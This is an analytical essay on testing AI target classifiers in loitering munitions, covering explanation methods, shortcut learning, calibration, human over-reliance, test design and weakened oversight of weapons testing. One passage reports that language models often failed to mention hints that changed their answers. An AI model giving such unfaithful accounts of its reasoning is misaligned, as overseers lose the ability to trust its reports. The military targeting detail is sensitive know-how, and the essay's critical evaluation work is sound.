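Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a score among the parts of a picture. A munition's classifier might give 0.10 to a blank picture, 0.40 to the vehicle alone, 0.55 to the background alone and 0.91 to the whole. Adding the vehicle raises the score by 0.30 when the picture is blank and by 0.36 when the background is already there, an average of 0.33. The same calculation for the background gives 0.48. The two averages add up to the full rise of 0.81, and the background contributes more than the vehicle. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, used this method to measure how far radar target classifiers depended on the clutter around vehicles.

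A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the picture that would alter the classifier's output. If painting out the gun barrel drops the score below the threshold, the barrel mattered. There are usually many such changes, and some produce pictures that no camera would take. A related method explains why the classifier gave one label rather than another. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) proposes tests for heat maps that answer questions such as "Why Car and not Truck?" The crew has the same kind of question. Tracks may explain why the classifier scored an object as a vehicle, but not why it scored the object higher as a tank than as a bulldozer.

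Engineers can also build a model that bases its answer on named features. The network first estimates how strongly the picture shows a turret, tracks or a gun barrel, and then calculates its answer from those estimates alone, often as a weighted sum whose weights anyone can read. The calculation must use only those estimates, because a model that can also work directly from the image may ignore them. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026), which concerns pain in the faces of sheep, describes a model that had both named clinical signs and a direct route from the image to the answer. The direct route was good enough that training did not make the model use the signs. The remedy was to remove that route. For radar, *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) builds its features from the simple geometric shapes that reflect a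 radar beam, so an engineer can compare the basis for the model's answer with physics.

### "Armoured vehicle, 0.91"

Twenty minutes after launch, the crew's display reads "armoured vehicle, 0.91". The heat map is brightest along the tree line behind the vehicle.

This gives the engineer something to investigate. Perhaps most of the armoured vehicles in the training pictures stood beside woods, and the classifier learned to recognise woods. One heat map can't establish that, but she can test it by covering the trees, covering the vehicle, or pasting the vehicle into an open field, and comparing the scores over a few thousand pictures.

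In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) ran controls of this sort on radar images. A network scored 99.1% on MSTAR, a standard set of ten military vehicles. When Shaya blanked out the vehicles in both training and test images, a network still identified 73.3% of them from the surroundings, against 10% by chance. On a newer set of 40 civilian vehicles, the figure was 63.3%, against 2.5% by chance.

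Shaya trained separate networks on the blanked images, so those figures show how much the background reveals, but not how much an ordinary network relies on it. Tests in new scenes are better evidence of that. A network trained on sandstone and bare soil scored 96.8% there but only 22.8% in factory, urban and woodland scenes, where a network given only the vehicles scored 30.8%. The background therefore explains some of the ordinary network's errors, but far from all of them, since even the vehicle-only network was wrong more than two times in three. A camera is a different sensor, but a network trained on photographs could learn the same shortcut.

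The crew can conclude less from the map, which only gives them a reason to doubt the 0.91 and look hard at the picture themselves. It doesn't show that the vehicle is harmless, because there may well be a tank under those branches. A map centred on the vehicle wouldn't prove that it is a tank either, since a classifier that mistakes a tractor for a tank may be using the pixels of the tractor itself.

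With good records, the investigator can establish that a warning appeared on the crew's screen and how long it stayed there. She can also run the same picture through the same version of the software. She can't learn from the map why the crew let the attack continue or why the training pictures contained so many trees. For the trees, she would need the developers' data records.

#### What the number means

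The 0.91 is a network output scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Developers train the network to give the right class a high score, but that alone doesn't make the score match how often the classification is correct. The score is calibrated if about 91% of the objects that receive roughly 0.91 really are armoured vehicles. Engineers can check this by counting how many test objects with scores near 0.91 are armoured vehicles, and they might find that 75% are.

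Even a score that passes this check on a test range can mislead over the square, where armoured vehicles may be rarer. Suppose half the objects on the range were armoured vehicles, and a score of 0.91 was right 91% of the time. An armoured vehicle was then about ten times as likely as anything else to receive that score (0.91 divided by 0.09). Over the square, perhaps one object in 20 is an armoured vehicle, so the odds before scoring are 1 to 19. A score of 0.91 raises them tenfold, to roughly 10 to 19, or a probability of about 35%. With the same classifier, nearly two in three attacks at that score would hit something else.

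The munition also scores every frame, so a tractor in view for several hundred frames has several hundred chances to pass the threshold. Its score at the moment of selection therefore tends to be higher than its typical score.

Finally, many classifiers can only choose among the classes they know. Shaya trained networks that had seen 30 types of vehicle from a certain angle, and ten other types only from an angle 45 degrees away. When shown the ten types from the first angle, the networks assigned 89.5% of the images to one of the other 30 types. Shaya calls such errors confident, but counted only which class the network chose and did not report its scores. Still, an ambulance of an unfamiliar model could plausibly appear on the crew's display as an armoured vehicle.

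### Whether the explanation is true of the model

All of this assumes that the heat map is faithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. People can't judge this by eye, because a map that highlights the tank looks convincing whether or not the classifier used the tank.

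Testers can check the map by scrambling the network's learned weights and drawing it again. Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods produced maps that barely changed, and such maps can't reflect what the network learned. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of the field, describes a second check, in which testers cover the brightest pixels first and average how far the score has fallen from its original value after each step. If the munition's score drops from 0.91 to 0.70, 0.45 and 0.30, the falls are 0.21, 0.46 and 0.61, which average 0.43. Covering pixels in random order should give a much smaller average if the map is accurate.

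A picture with grey patches is unlike anything in the training data, so the score in this test may fall merely because the picture is strange. Hooker and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining the network on the altered pictures, and several heat-map methods then did little better than random rankings. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* adds that results depend on the size of the patches, what fills them, and which class's score the testers track. A supplier free to choose all three could probably find a version of the test that its product passes.

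A third common measure is whether the map's brightest pixel falls inside a box drawn around the object. This would be a poor contract requirement. If the classifier relies on the tree line, a faithful map will miss the box, so a supplier who wanted to pass would have a reason to prefer a method that draws convincing maps, even if they are inaccurate.

Even a heat map that passes every faithfulness test shows only where in an image the evidence for a classification lies, not what that evidence is. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) retells an example from Rudin in which two heat maps of the same picture, one giving the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other for a transverse flute, are almost identical.

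### Whether explanations help people decide

Much of this research began with the military. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, formulated its Explainable AI programme in 2015 to help users understand AI systems, trust them appropriately and manage them well. When the agency was about to assess the programme's first phase, Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, described the hope that operators would watch a weapon in simulation, study its explanations and decide which tasks to delegate to it.

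The hope for explainability depends on people using explanations to tell good advice from bad. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues tested this on more than 1,500 people. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), those who saw an explanation with each recommendation accepted more recommendations, including wrong ones.

Later experiments have mostly found the same problem. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), text explanations persuaded people with no experience of AI in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. People with experience were persuaded less often, in 51.1% and 36.9% of cases. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) got 37.0% of a hard task right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% when they also saw an explanation,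 although they had become more confident. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) is more favourable: explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, with a margin of error from 0% to 33%. But they raised acceptance of right and wrong advice by similar amounts, so the gain did not come from people spotting the AI's mistakes.

Explanations help more in tasks where people can check them. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* covers two randomised experiments, one with factory workers looking for faulty electronics and one with radiologists looking for lung lesions. Everyone received the AI's score, and those who also received a heat map did better. A radiologist can look at the highlighted patch and see whether it contains a lesion. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* likewise concludes from earlier research that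 explanations help largely to the extent that people can use them to verify the output. Uninformative explanations can be worse than none. In an experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people who trained with them became worse at predicting what a classifier would do.

The munition's crew fall somewhere between the radiologist and the novice. If the picture is sharp and the map points to a gun barrel, they can look for the barrel. If the picture is grainy and the vehicle is half hidden, the map may only make a guess seem more credible.

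There is little direct evidence from soldiers. *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, tested a replica of a targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. It found more reluctance to follow the algorithm than blind acceptance, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. Explanations reduced the reluctance and prompted more thoughtful evaluation. Whether less reluctance is an improvement depends on how often the recommendations should be followed. The review *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* cites a simulated military target-detection task in which the degree of transparency did not significantly affect trust.

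Results averaged over many settings favor explanations more than these individual studies do. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* cites a meta-analysis of 89 experiments by Sargent and colleagues, who found that transparency improved error rates, speed and situational awareness. They also found that it may lead people to over-rely on the model when it is wrong. That risk is serious for a weapon, because the crew's power to break off an attack matters most when the classifier has made a mistake.

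Designers can try to counter over-reliance. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), an assistant gave reasons against its own answer whenever the user's trust was high, which reduced over-reliance in almost every setting. A munition has no easy way to measure its crew's trust, but the display could always show the strongest evidence against the target next to the score. The crew would need time to read it, however. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that persuasive explanations made response times longer and more variable without making decisions more accurate.

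#### Explanations that a language model writes

The explanations in that experiment came from a large language model, and operators may soon use such models to explain target identifications too. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB outline an assistant that helps an operator identify a target through a chat window. Its explanations would be far easier to follow under pressure than a heat map.

But a language model's written reasoning is itself model output and need not record what produced the answer. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse. An operator reading a fluent paragraph about a vehicle's turret could not tell from the text alone whether it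 described what produced the answer. Written reasoning can still give engineers and investigators useful leads if they test it as they would a heat map.

### Wood's case against relying on explanations

Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, accepts that explanations are valuable to engineers and troubleshooters. He doubts that they are much help to the people who use a weapon in the field, and he thinks they could do harm.

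Wood begins with weapons that have no AI. A missile that homes in on radar signals follows simple rules, and its users need to predict when it will work. Someone can predict a machine well without being able to explain it. Where a weapon does contain opaque AI, Wood's argument depends on whether anyone is supervising it. If nobody is, nobody can read an explanation during the attack. Reading one beforehand hardly helps, because a list of everything that might influence the weapon would be too long to use, and a short list would leave out things that matter.

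That leaves weapons with a supervisor, such as the munition while its link holds. For these, Wood argues that a brief explanation will omit subtle factors, while a full one takes too long to read in combat and may require a computer scientist's training to understand. He also expects explanations to weaken the team, because commanders may come to believe that anyone can operate a system that explains itself, or that a crew trained on one model can switch to another. Explainability could become a "check box" that gets a weapon approved even though nobody is competent to handle it. Wood cites the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. He blames failures of teamwork and communication, which explainable software would not have fixed. He would invest in making people closely familiar with their machines, as dog handlers are with their dogs.

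The experiments on reliance support much of this, since people accept wrong answers that come with reasons and take longer to decide. Wood is also clearly right about the munition once an enemy has jammed the link.

His alternative is weaker for this weapon. A dog handler works with the same dog for years, but a loitering munition is destroyed in its first successful attack, and its replacement may run a classifier that engineers retrained last month. A crew's familiarity also depends on where it trains, and Shaya's network fell from 96.8% to 22.8% when the scenery changed. A crew that had watched it only over bare soil would have predicted its behavior badly despite knowing it well. An engineer who explained that the network looks at the trees would have warned them. The split between design and use is therefore less clean than Wood makes it, because before launch a crew needs to know some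 of what engineers find out.

### Whether commanders need explanations to obey the law

The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* makes the opposing case that militaries should give explainability more priority because proportionality rests on human judgment. It cites Canada's position that a commander must have an "honest and reasonable expectation" of what an attack will contribute, and Germany's statement that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible. A commander who can't understand how an AI system reached its output may struggle to form such an expectation.

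Salmanowitz's version is more practical. Explanations from simulated attacks would show which cues a weapon uses to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and in which situations it can't. Designers might even program a weapon to fire only if its own explanation met certain criteria. Responsibility would be easier to trace, because whoever delegated the task would have known what they were handing over.

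This argument has merit, but it doesn't establish a legal need for a heat map during the dive. A commander's expectation can be reasonable if it rests on sound tests in similar terrain, much as commanders rely on the known spread of artillery shells without studying metallurgy. Explaining the score wouldn't help with proportionality either, because the score leaves out the people nearby. The case for explainability is stronger before launch and after a strike. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points to the treaty provisions on commanders' own duties and on failure to act. A commander who hears that munitions have hit two tractors must act, but without finding the cause can do little except stop using the munitions.

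### Proposals to limit the principle

Some scholars want to narrow the explainability principle for autonomous weapons. On one reading, NATO's phrase "appropriately understandable" does not require some algorithms to be understandable at all. There are three main arguments for this.

The most accurate classifiers are often the hardest to explain, and a less accurate weapon may kill more civilians. If requiring an explanation would make a weapon less accurate and only satisfy curiosity after the event, accuracy should take priority. But a test score can hide a flaw that an explanation would expose, as a score of 99.1% on MSTAR did. An engineer who discovers before fielding that a classifier relies on the tree line rather than the target can prevent deaths. The trade-off is also not fixed, since researchers are building target recognisers meant to be both accurate and interpretable.

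An enemy who learned what the classifier looks for could paint or park his vehicles to fool it. Marijan likewise notes that openness about how systems work may help attackers poison their data. This is a good reason to classify the explanations but a weaker reason not to produce them, because the enemy may still find the weakness by trial and error while the weapon's owner remains unaware of it.

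Practitioners come to trust a black-box system that keeps being right, as some radiologists have. That works when they learn promptly about its errors, but a weapon crew often never finds out what its munition hit.

Another difficulty, according to Marijan, is that many explanations are approximations, because they come from a simpler model that imitates the complicated one. Some scholars call the result "ersatz understanding". This affects how much explanation anyone should demand, since a rule requiring one for every output would produce many such approximations.

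A narrower explainability principle therefore makes sense if its requirements depend on who needs the explanation. Before the weapon is fielded, engineers should have to explain how its classifier generally behaves. Investigators should be able to reconstruct a strike. The crew need a plain account of where the weapon fails, and a live explanation only if trials show that it helps them stop bad attacks.

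### Requirements that testers could check

A programme office could write the following into the munition's specification, with its own figures for each threshold:

- **Shortcuts.** For every trained version, the developer reports accuracy on whole pictures, on vehicles alone and on backgrounds alone, in places absent from the training data. Accuracy in new places stays above a stated minimum.
- **Faithfulness.** Heat maps change when testers scramble the network's weights. Covering the brightest regions lowers the score by a stated margin more than covering random ones, with a patch size and filling that the testers choose.
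- **Scores.** In each type of terrain, and with a realistic mix of vehicles, the share of correct identifications at each displayed score lies within a stated distance of that score. Otherwise the display shows no number.
- **Unfamiliar conditions.** The display warns the crew when the camera angle, the terrain or the weather lies outside what the testers covered. Shaya recommends a similar rule for radar, in which the system refers the image to an analyst when the angle is too far from any in its library.
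- **Briefing.** After training, crews can predict in which of a set of new scenes the classifier will fail, at a stated rate of success.
- **Live explanations.** Crews decide on real and false targets with and without the explanation, in the seconds a dive allows. The explanation stays in the design only if crews stop more wrong attacks with it and don't abort many more right ones. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) offers a way to score this, by recording people's decisions before and after they see the interface and counting how often they abandon a correct judgment for wrong advice.
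- **Replay.** An investigator who has only the records can run the stored picture through the stored software and obtain the same score.

The last requirement depends on what the munition and the crew's console log. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB propose logging everything the system shows and every click the user makes, so that a reviewer can tell whether an officer had seen a warning. For the munition, the log would need:

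- the version of the software and a link to its training data and test results;
- the crew's settings: the square, the time limit, the target class and the threshold;
- the position, height and camera angle at each moment, and whether the link was up;
- the score of every object in every frame, with the full picture for each score near the threshold;
- what the crew's display showed, including any heat map or warning, and for how long;
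- every order the crew gave, with the time they sent it and the time the munition received it.

The munition should send the image it used to select its target before it begins to dive. If an enemy has jammed the link, that image will survive only in a recorder built to withstand the explosion. Unless the specification requires one, nobody will be able to reconstruct those strikes.

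## Reliability: what it would take to show it

With good records, an investigator can work out why one munition hit a tractor, but not how often other munitions will do the same. The US Department of Defense's reliability principle addresses that by requiring "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing for as long as the system is in service. The Defense Innovation Board's 2019 draft was slightly more demanding, with "domain of use" instead of the adopted text's "uses" and "robustness" instead of "effectiveness". Attacking armoured vehicles is a use, while a domain would normally also include conditions such as daylight, open farmland and no snow. A robust system keeps working when those conditions change.

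### What the percentage counts

A reliability figure means very little without the conditions it applies to. Wood's *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of a rifle. How often it jams depends on whether it is fired in a laboratory, a temperate forest, a swamp or a sandy desert, and on whether the shooter clears the sand from the breech.

Figures from real attacks vary even more. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, tracks how many of Russia's Shahed-type drones hit their targets in Ukraine. The share fell to 5% in some very large or deep attacks, and reached 66% on 9 August 2025. It also depends on which drones are counted: in December 2025, about 17% of all the drones hit, but 28% of the strike drones did. These drones are not a test of AI targeting, but a single hit rate for them would be misleading.

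A developer who promises that the loitering munition is 99% reliable must therefore say what the 99% refers to. It could be the share of launches that end in an explosion, of dives that hit the selected object, or of selected objects that really were armoured vehicles. By the first two measures, an accurate dive onto an ambulance would count as a success, even though it is a far worse error than missing a tank and landing in a field, which wastes money.

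### How many trials it takes

Suppose that each trial shows the munition one vehicle, and that it succeeds if it classifies the vehicle correctly. If the true success rate is R and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. Testers who want to claim a rate of at least R with 95% confidence need a run so long that a munition with a lower rate would complete it less than 5% of the time. They set Rⁿ equal to 0.05, take logarithms of both sides, and get:

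n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

For a rate of 99%, that is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, which they round up to 299.

| Success rate to show | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

Each extra nine of reliability requires about ten times as many trials. Allowing for failures also raises the number. To show 99% reliability, a test plan that allows one failure needs 473 trials, and one that allows two needs 628. The testers must choose the plan beforehand, because if they keep going after each failure until they reach the target, they no longer have 95% confidence in the result.

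These numbers are manageable for a classifier. Testers can fly the munition without its warhead, show it dozens of vehicles on each flight, and run stored pictures through the software overnight. But the formula assumes that the trials are independent and match the conditions in which the army will use the weapon.

Trials that use stored pictures can easily fail to be independent. Shaya points out that radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates. Suppose the 299 trials are really 23 pictures each of 13 vehicles, and the results for two pictures of the same vehicle have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (23 − 1) × 0.5, which is 12. That leaves the equivalent of about 25 independent trials and, even if all of them succeed, they support a claim of only 89% reliability.

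The assumption about conditions is harder to meet. A programme office might want to show 99% reliability in each of four kinds of terrain, in three kinds of weather, by day and by night, for vehicles that are bare, under netting or under branches. That makes 72 combinations, and at 299 trials each, the office would need 21,528 trials without a failure. It could instead run 299 trials in total, in a random mix of conditions, but the mix would have to match the conditions of the next war, which nobody can know. The average could also hide a combination in which the classifier nearly always fails.

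### How war departs from the test

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or tested and those in which it is used. Shaya's radar networks, which failed so often in new scenes, show how large its effect can be. Ordinary cameras have the same problem. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran one classifier on images of military vehicles cut from three videos from Ukraine. It got 81% right in the first video, 45% in the second and 88% in the third, differences they link to video quality. The classifier was a general-purpose model with no special training for the task, so a fielded weapon should do better, but a test on only the first and third videos would not have revealed the drop in accuracy on the second.

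Testers can't try every possible picture, so they need to find out which conditions matter. Alblas and colleagues, who work mostly for the Dutch research organisation TNO, tried to automate part of this search. One model grouped the test pictures by their surroundings, and another described each group in a few words so that an engineer could see where errors were concentrated. On photographs of dogs, the method picked out operationally relevant disturbances that the researchers had added. On pictures of military vehicles, the descriptions of different groups overlapped, and the researchers do not think the results justify fully automatic checks yet.

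Camouflage is a distribution shift that the enemy causes on purpose. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on bare military vehicles and found that it did substantially worse on vehicles under branches, netting or multispectral covers, which also hide heat. They then used an image generator to add camouflage to the training pictures. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines missed vehicles, wrong labels and badly placed boxes, this raised the detector's score by 20.1 points for branches and 14.4 for netting. For multispectral covers, the gain was only 4.4 points, even after extra training of the image generator. The detector had learned from only 24 real pictures of each vehicle type, and the photographs were close-ups from the ground, so the gains might be larger or smaller for a munition that detects vehicles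 from the air. Stein and colleagues rightly tested on real photographs. If a supplier tested on generated images as well as training on them, the result would mostly show how well the detector recognised generated camouflage.

Buying an existing detector doesn't avoid the problem. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, whose team included staff of Kongsberg, Rheinmetall and HENSOLDT, tested eight families of public detectors on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway (*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, 2026). The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not tell a tank from a van. The best approached 30% on a scale similar to the one above, which does not mean that it missed 70% of the objects. Extra training on civilian drone footage improved the detectors' results on footage from the air and worsened them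 on footage from the ground. A buyer who tests in only one set of conditions can even choose the wrong product. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a comparison of landmine detectors, the ranking changed between familiar and new conditions, and larger models did not consistently hold up better than small ones.

Recognition also depends on the viewing angle. When the training images were taken from an angle 15 degrees away from the test angle, Shaya's networks recognised 57% of vehicles on average. This fell to 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. The usual test score doesn't show how well a network will perform when conditions change. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, and the ordinary network both scored 99.1% on the MSTAR vehicles. With the vehicles blanked out, SARATR-X scored 79.2%, about six points more than the ordinary network, so it had learned even more from the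 background.

An enemy makes all this worse than bad weather does, because he looks for the classifier's weaknesses. Suppose the munition fails against 1% of vehicles in testing because they carry a certain kind of screen. Once the enemy notices, he will fit that screen to every tank, or build decoys with the shapes that the classifier identifies as targets. The 99% success rate from testing was accurate only while nobody had reacted to the weapon.

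#### One model, one error

The munitions' errors aren't independent of each other either. Suppose an army launches 100 munitions in a day, each with a 1% chance of choosing the wrong target. If the errors were independent, the army could expect one wrong attack a day on average, and ten or more on fewer than one day in a million. But all 100 run the same classifier. Perhaps the 1% comes entirely from one model of ambulance, which the classifier always mistakes for an armoured carrier. Most days would then have no wrong attacks, but on a day of fighting near a hospital that uses those ambulances, there could be dozens before anyone understood what was happening.

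Soldiers who trained together also share some mistakes, but they rarely all make the same one at the same time. Software has an advantage because engineers who find the error can correct it in every munition not yet launched. Until they do, the long-run average error rate gives a commander little idea of how bad the errors could be on a single day.

### Why half the nominations can be wrong

A classifier that performs exactly as tested can still make a poor weapon when targets are rare, which is also why the displayed 0.91 was misleading. Suppose munitions search an area with 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are lawful targets. Over the whole time each vehicle is in view, the classifier detects 95% of the targets and gives a false alarm for 1% of the other vehicles. On average, it correctly nominates 9.5 of the 10 targets and wrongly nominates 9.9 of the other 990 vehicles. About half of its 19.4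 nominations are therefore wrong, even though it classifies about 99% of the vehicles correctly.

A loitering munition acts on its first nomination. If it meets the vehicles in random order, it is about as likely to dive on a tractor or an ambulance as on a tank. With the same classifier and other mixtures of vehicles, the result is very different:

| Lawful targets among 1,000 vehicles | Correct nominations | Wrong nominations | Share wrong |
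|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 5 | 1% |
| 100 | 95 | 9 | 9% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 9.99 | 91% |

A test range tends to resemble the top row, because testers who have paid for tanks want the images to include them, while a town behind the front resembles the bottom two rows. The crew's choice of search square therefore affects the error rate at least as much as most improvements to the classifier would.

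Developers can raise the score threshold for nominating a target. If that cut detection to 60% and false alarms to 0.1%, the munitions would nominate 6 of the 10 targets and about one other vehicle, so 86% of the nominations would be right, but they would miss the other four targets. To get 99% of nominations right while still detecting 95% of the targets, the army would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000. By the formula above, showing such a rate would take a test on about 31,000 civilian vehicles in a row with no false alarms.

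### Retraining, and the military's safety standard

All these trials test one version of the software. Retraining the classifier changes its weights and could change its answer for any picture. More data can make some answers worse. Shaya's networks were tested on ten vehicle types that appeared in their training images only from 45 degrees away from the test angle. They got 9.0% right when the training images showed the other 30 types from the test angle, and 22.4% when no type was shown from that angle. If engineers retrained the munition's classifier with thousands of new pictures of tanks and none of ambulances, it could get worse at recognising ambulances while its average score improved.

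An army that updated the classifier monthly would need 3,588 failure-free trials a year to keep showing 99% reliability in a single set of conditions. Engineers should rerun old pictures after each update, since this takes little effort and quickly reveals what the update has broken. But as they keep adjusting the classifier until it passes, the old pictures become part of its training. The old pictures also can't show camouflage that the enemy adopted after they were taken.

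The US Department of Defense's general standard for system safety, *MIL-STD-882E*, has programmes rate most hazards by the severity and probability of a possible accident. For software, it states that the chance of failure is hard to determine and that engineers can't estimate it as they would for hardware, so it replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has. Programmes combine that with severity to determine how thorough the checks must be, which the standard calls the level of rigour.

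A wrong attack by the munition could kill, so the severity is "catastrophic". If the link is jammed, nobody can detect a fault and step in, so the software belongs in the most autonomous category. If the link is working and there is time to break off the attack, the software belongs in the next category down. At this severity, both categories require the strictest checks: analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety testing. For the same classifier at headquarters, the programme might be able to leave out the code analysis if officers had several independent ways to catch its errors.

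Code analysis works very well for some parts of the munition. A reviewer can read the few lines that end the mission at 40 minutes and be nearly certain that they work. She can't do the same for the classifier, whose behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers, so most of the evidence about it has to come from trials.

The standard also ranks the ways of reducing a risk. Removing the hazard by design comes first, and warnings, procedures and training come near the end. For hazards that could kill, programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. Telling crews to look out for ambulances would therefore be a weak remedy for a classifier that confuses ambulances with tanks. Any change to the software, the users or the mission requires the programme to return to its list of hazards, which is a sensible rule for retraining. A programme that skips the strict checks may still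 keep its weapon, but it must record the risk as high. Its manager then chooses whether to pay for the checks or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk.

### What the war in Ukraine has measured

Ukraine ought to be the best source of evidence, since its forces use AI-guided drones in large numbers against an enemy who adapts. The most quoted figure comes from Kateryna Bondar's CSIS report *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which is based on dozens of interviews with drone makers and Ukrainian officials. It reports that autonomous navigation, in which the drone steers itself over the last stretch, raised the success rate of attacks from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, so one or two drones could often do what had taken eight or nine. A large improvement is plausible because the operator no longer has to hold a radio link through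 jamming.

The figure is an estimate from people who build or use the drones, not a result from a controlled trial. The starting point is also uncertain. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* reports that an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters the hit rate of manually controlled drones had fallen to 30–50%. Compared with that rate, 70–80% would be an improvement of 1.4 to 2.7 times, while CSIS gives three to four times. The two sources may have been describing different drones, months or parts of the front.

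More importantly, these rates measure how often a weapon hits a target that a person has usually chosen, not how often software picks the wrong vehicle. CSIS found that engagement decisions remained with people and that AI-guided strikes were not very precise. Ukrainian forces expected them to land within a "reasonable radius". One company told CSIS that its guidance kit recognises tanks, trucks, civilian cars and infantry, and locks on from 1 km away with a precision of about 90 cm, but CSIS gives no misidentification rate for the kit. CSIS credits AI with seeing through camouflage and decoys that fool people. It also lists inflatable tanks, false artillery, fog and snow among the things that confuse target recognition, and concludes that the models need constant new data from the front.

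Autonomy has since become far more common. In 2024 about 0.5% of the drones Ukraine bought had AI guidance, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the military wanted at least half in 2025. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who reported more than 10,000 launches of the American-made munition in three months by September 2026. Its optical system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, and most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The source gave neither a hit rate nor a count of wrong targets. The maker developed the guidance system itself, so a fault in it could affect thousands of munitions at once.

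To measure attacks on the wrong targets, someone would have to establish what each munition hit, often deep in enemy territory and after the weapon had destroyed itself. Ukraine may have partial figures, but it has good reason to keep them secret. Public evidence supports the claim that AI guidance helps drones reach their targets, but it doesn't show that software can be trusted to choose those targets.

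### Who checks the tests

In the United States, the military services run most weapon tests, and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees them. Congress created the office in 1983 after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed in tests, as POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* recounts. Congress wanted people outside a weapon's programme to judge whether the weapon works.

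On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop every function that the law did not require and to cut its staff. He expected this to save $300 million a year and get weapons to the troops faster, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office's authorised civilian posts listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) total 89 before the order, 30 a month later and 45 by January 2026. (Breaking Defense reports 126 posts before the cut, 106 of them filled, perhaps because its count includes more administrative staff.) The land warfare group, which would probably oversee an army's loitering munition, went from 19 posts to 4, and then to 5.

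The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Some of that drop reflects programmes the Pentagon had cancelled or merged rather than weaker oversight. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They also worried that the services might use a faster acquisition route to avoid some tests. For about two months the office had trouble accessing test data because work had stopped on a support contract. CBS News reported in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* that the Pentagon had terminated all of the office's tasks at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which supplied its analysts.

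DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), by contrast, states that the office continued to ensure adequate testing and provide rigorous, independent evaluations. Both accounts could be true of a conventional gun or truck, because experienced testers know what to look for. A classifier that changes every month needs more oversight than a truck, and the people overseeing it need to understand machine learning.

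The office is also short of money. The 2025 reorganisation cut its budget by 80%, according to a news report cited in a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The next budget request would cut it by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Yet the bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would give the same office the job of making sure that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries". It would also set up a repository of failures and near misses, which could supply some of the evidence missing from Ukraine. If Congress assigns the job without providing the staff, the office will have to rely largely on what the services and their suppliers choose to send it.

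GAO found in December 2025 that the Pentagon's test policies did not fully follow leading practice, such as involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds. It made 13 recommendations, and *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* reported that the Pentagon fully accepted seven.

### How reliable is reliable enough

Even perfect tests would not settle how reliable an autonomous weapon must be, because the law of armed conflict sets no minimum percentage. It forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, and critics of autonomous weapons argue that a machine that can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians is such a weapon. This suggests an absolute standard, a level of reliability that any weapon must reach however bad the alternatives are.

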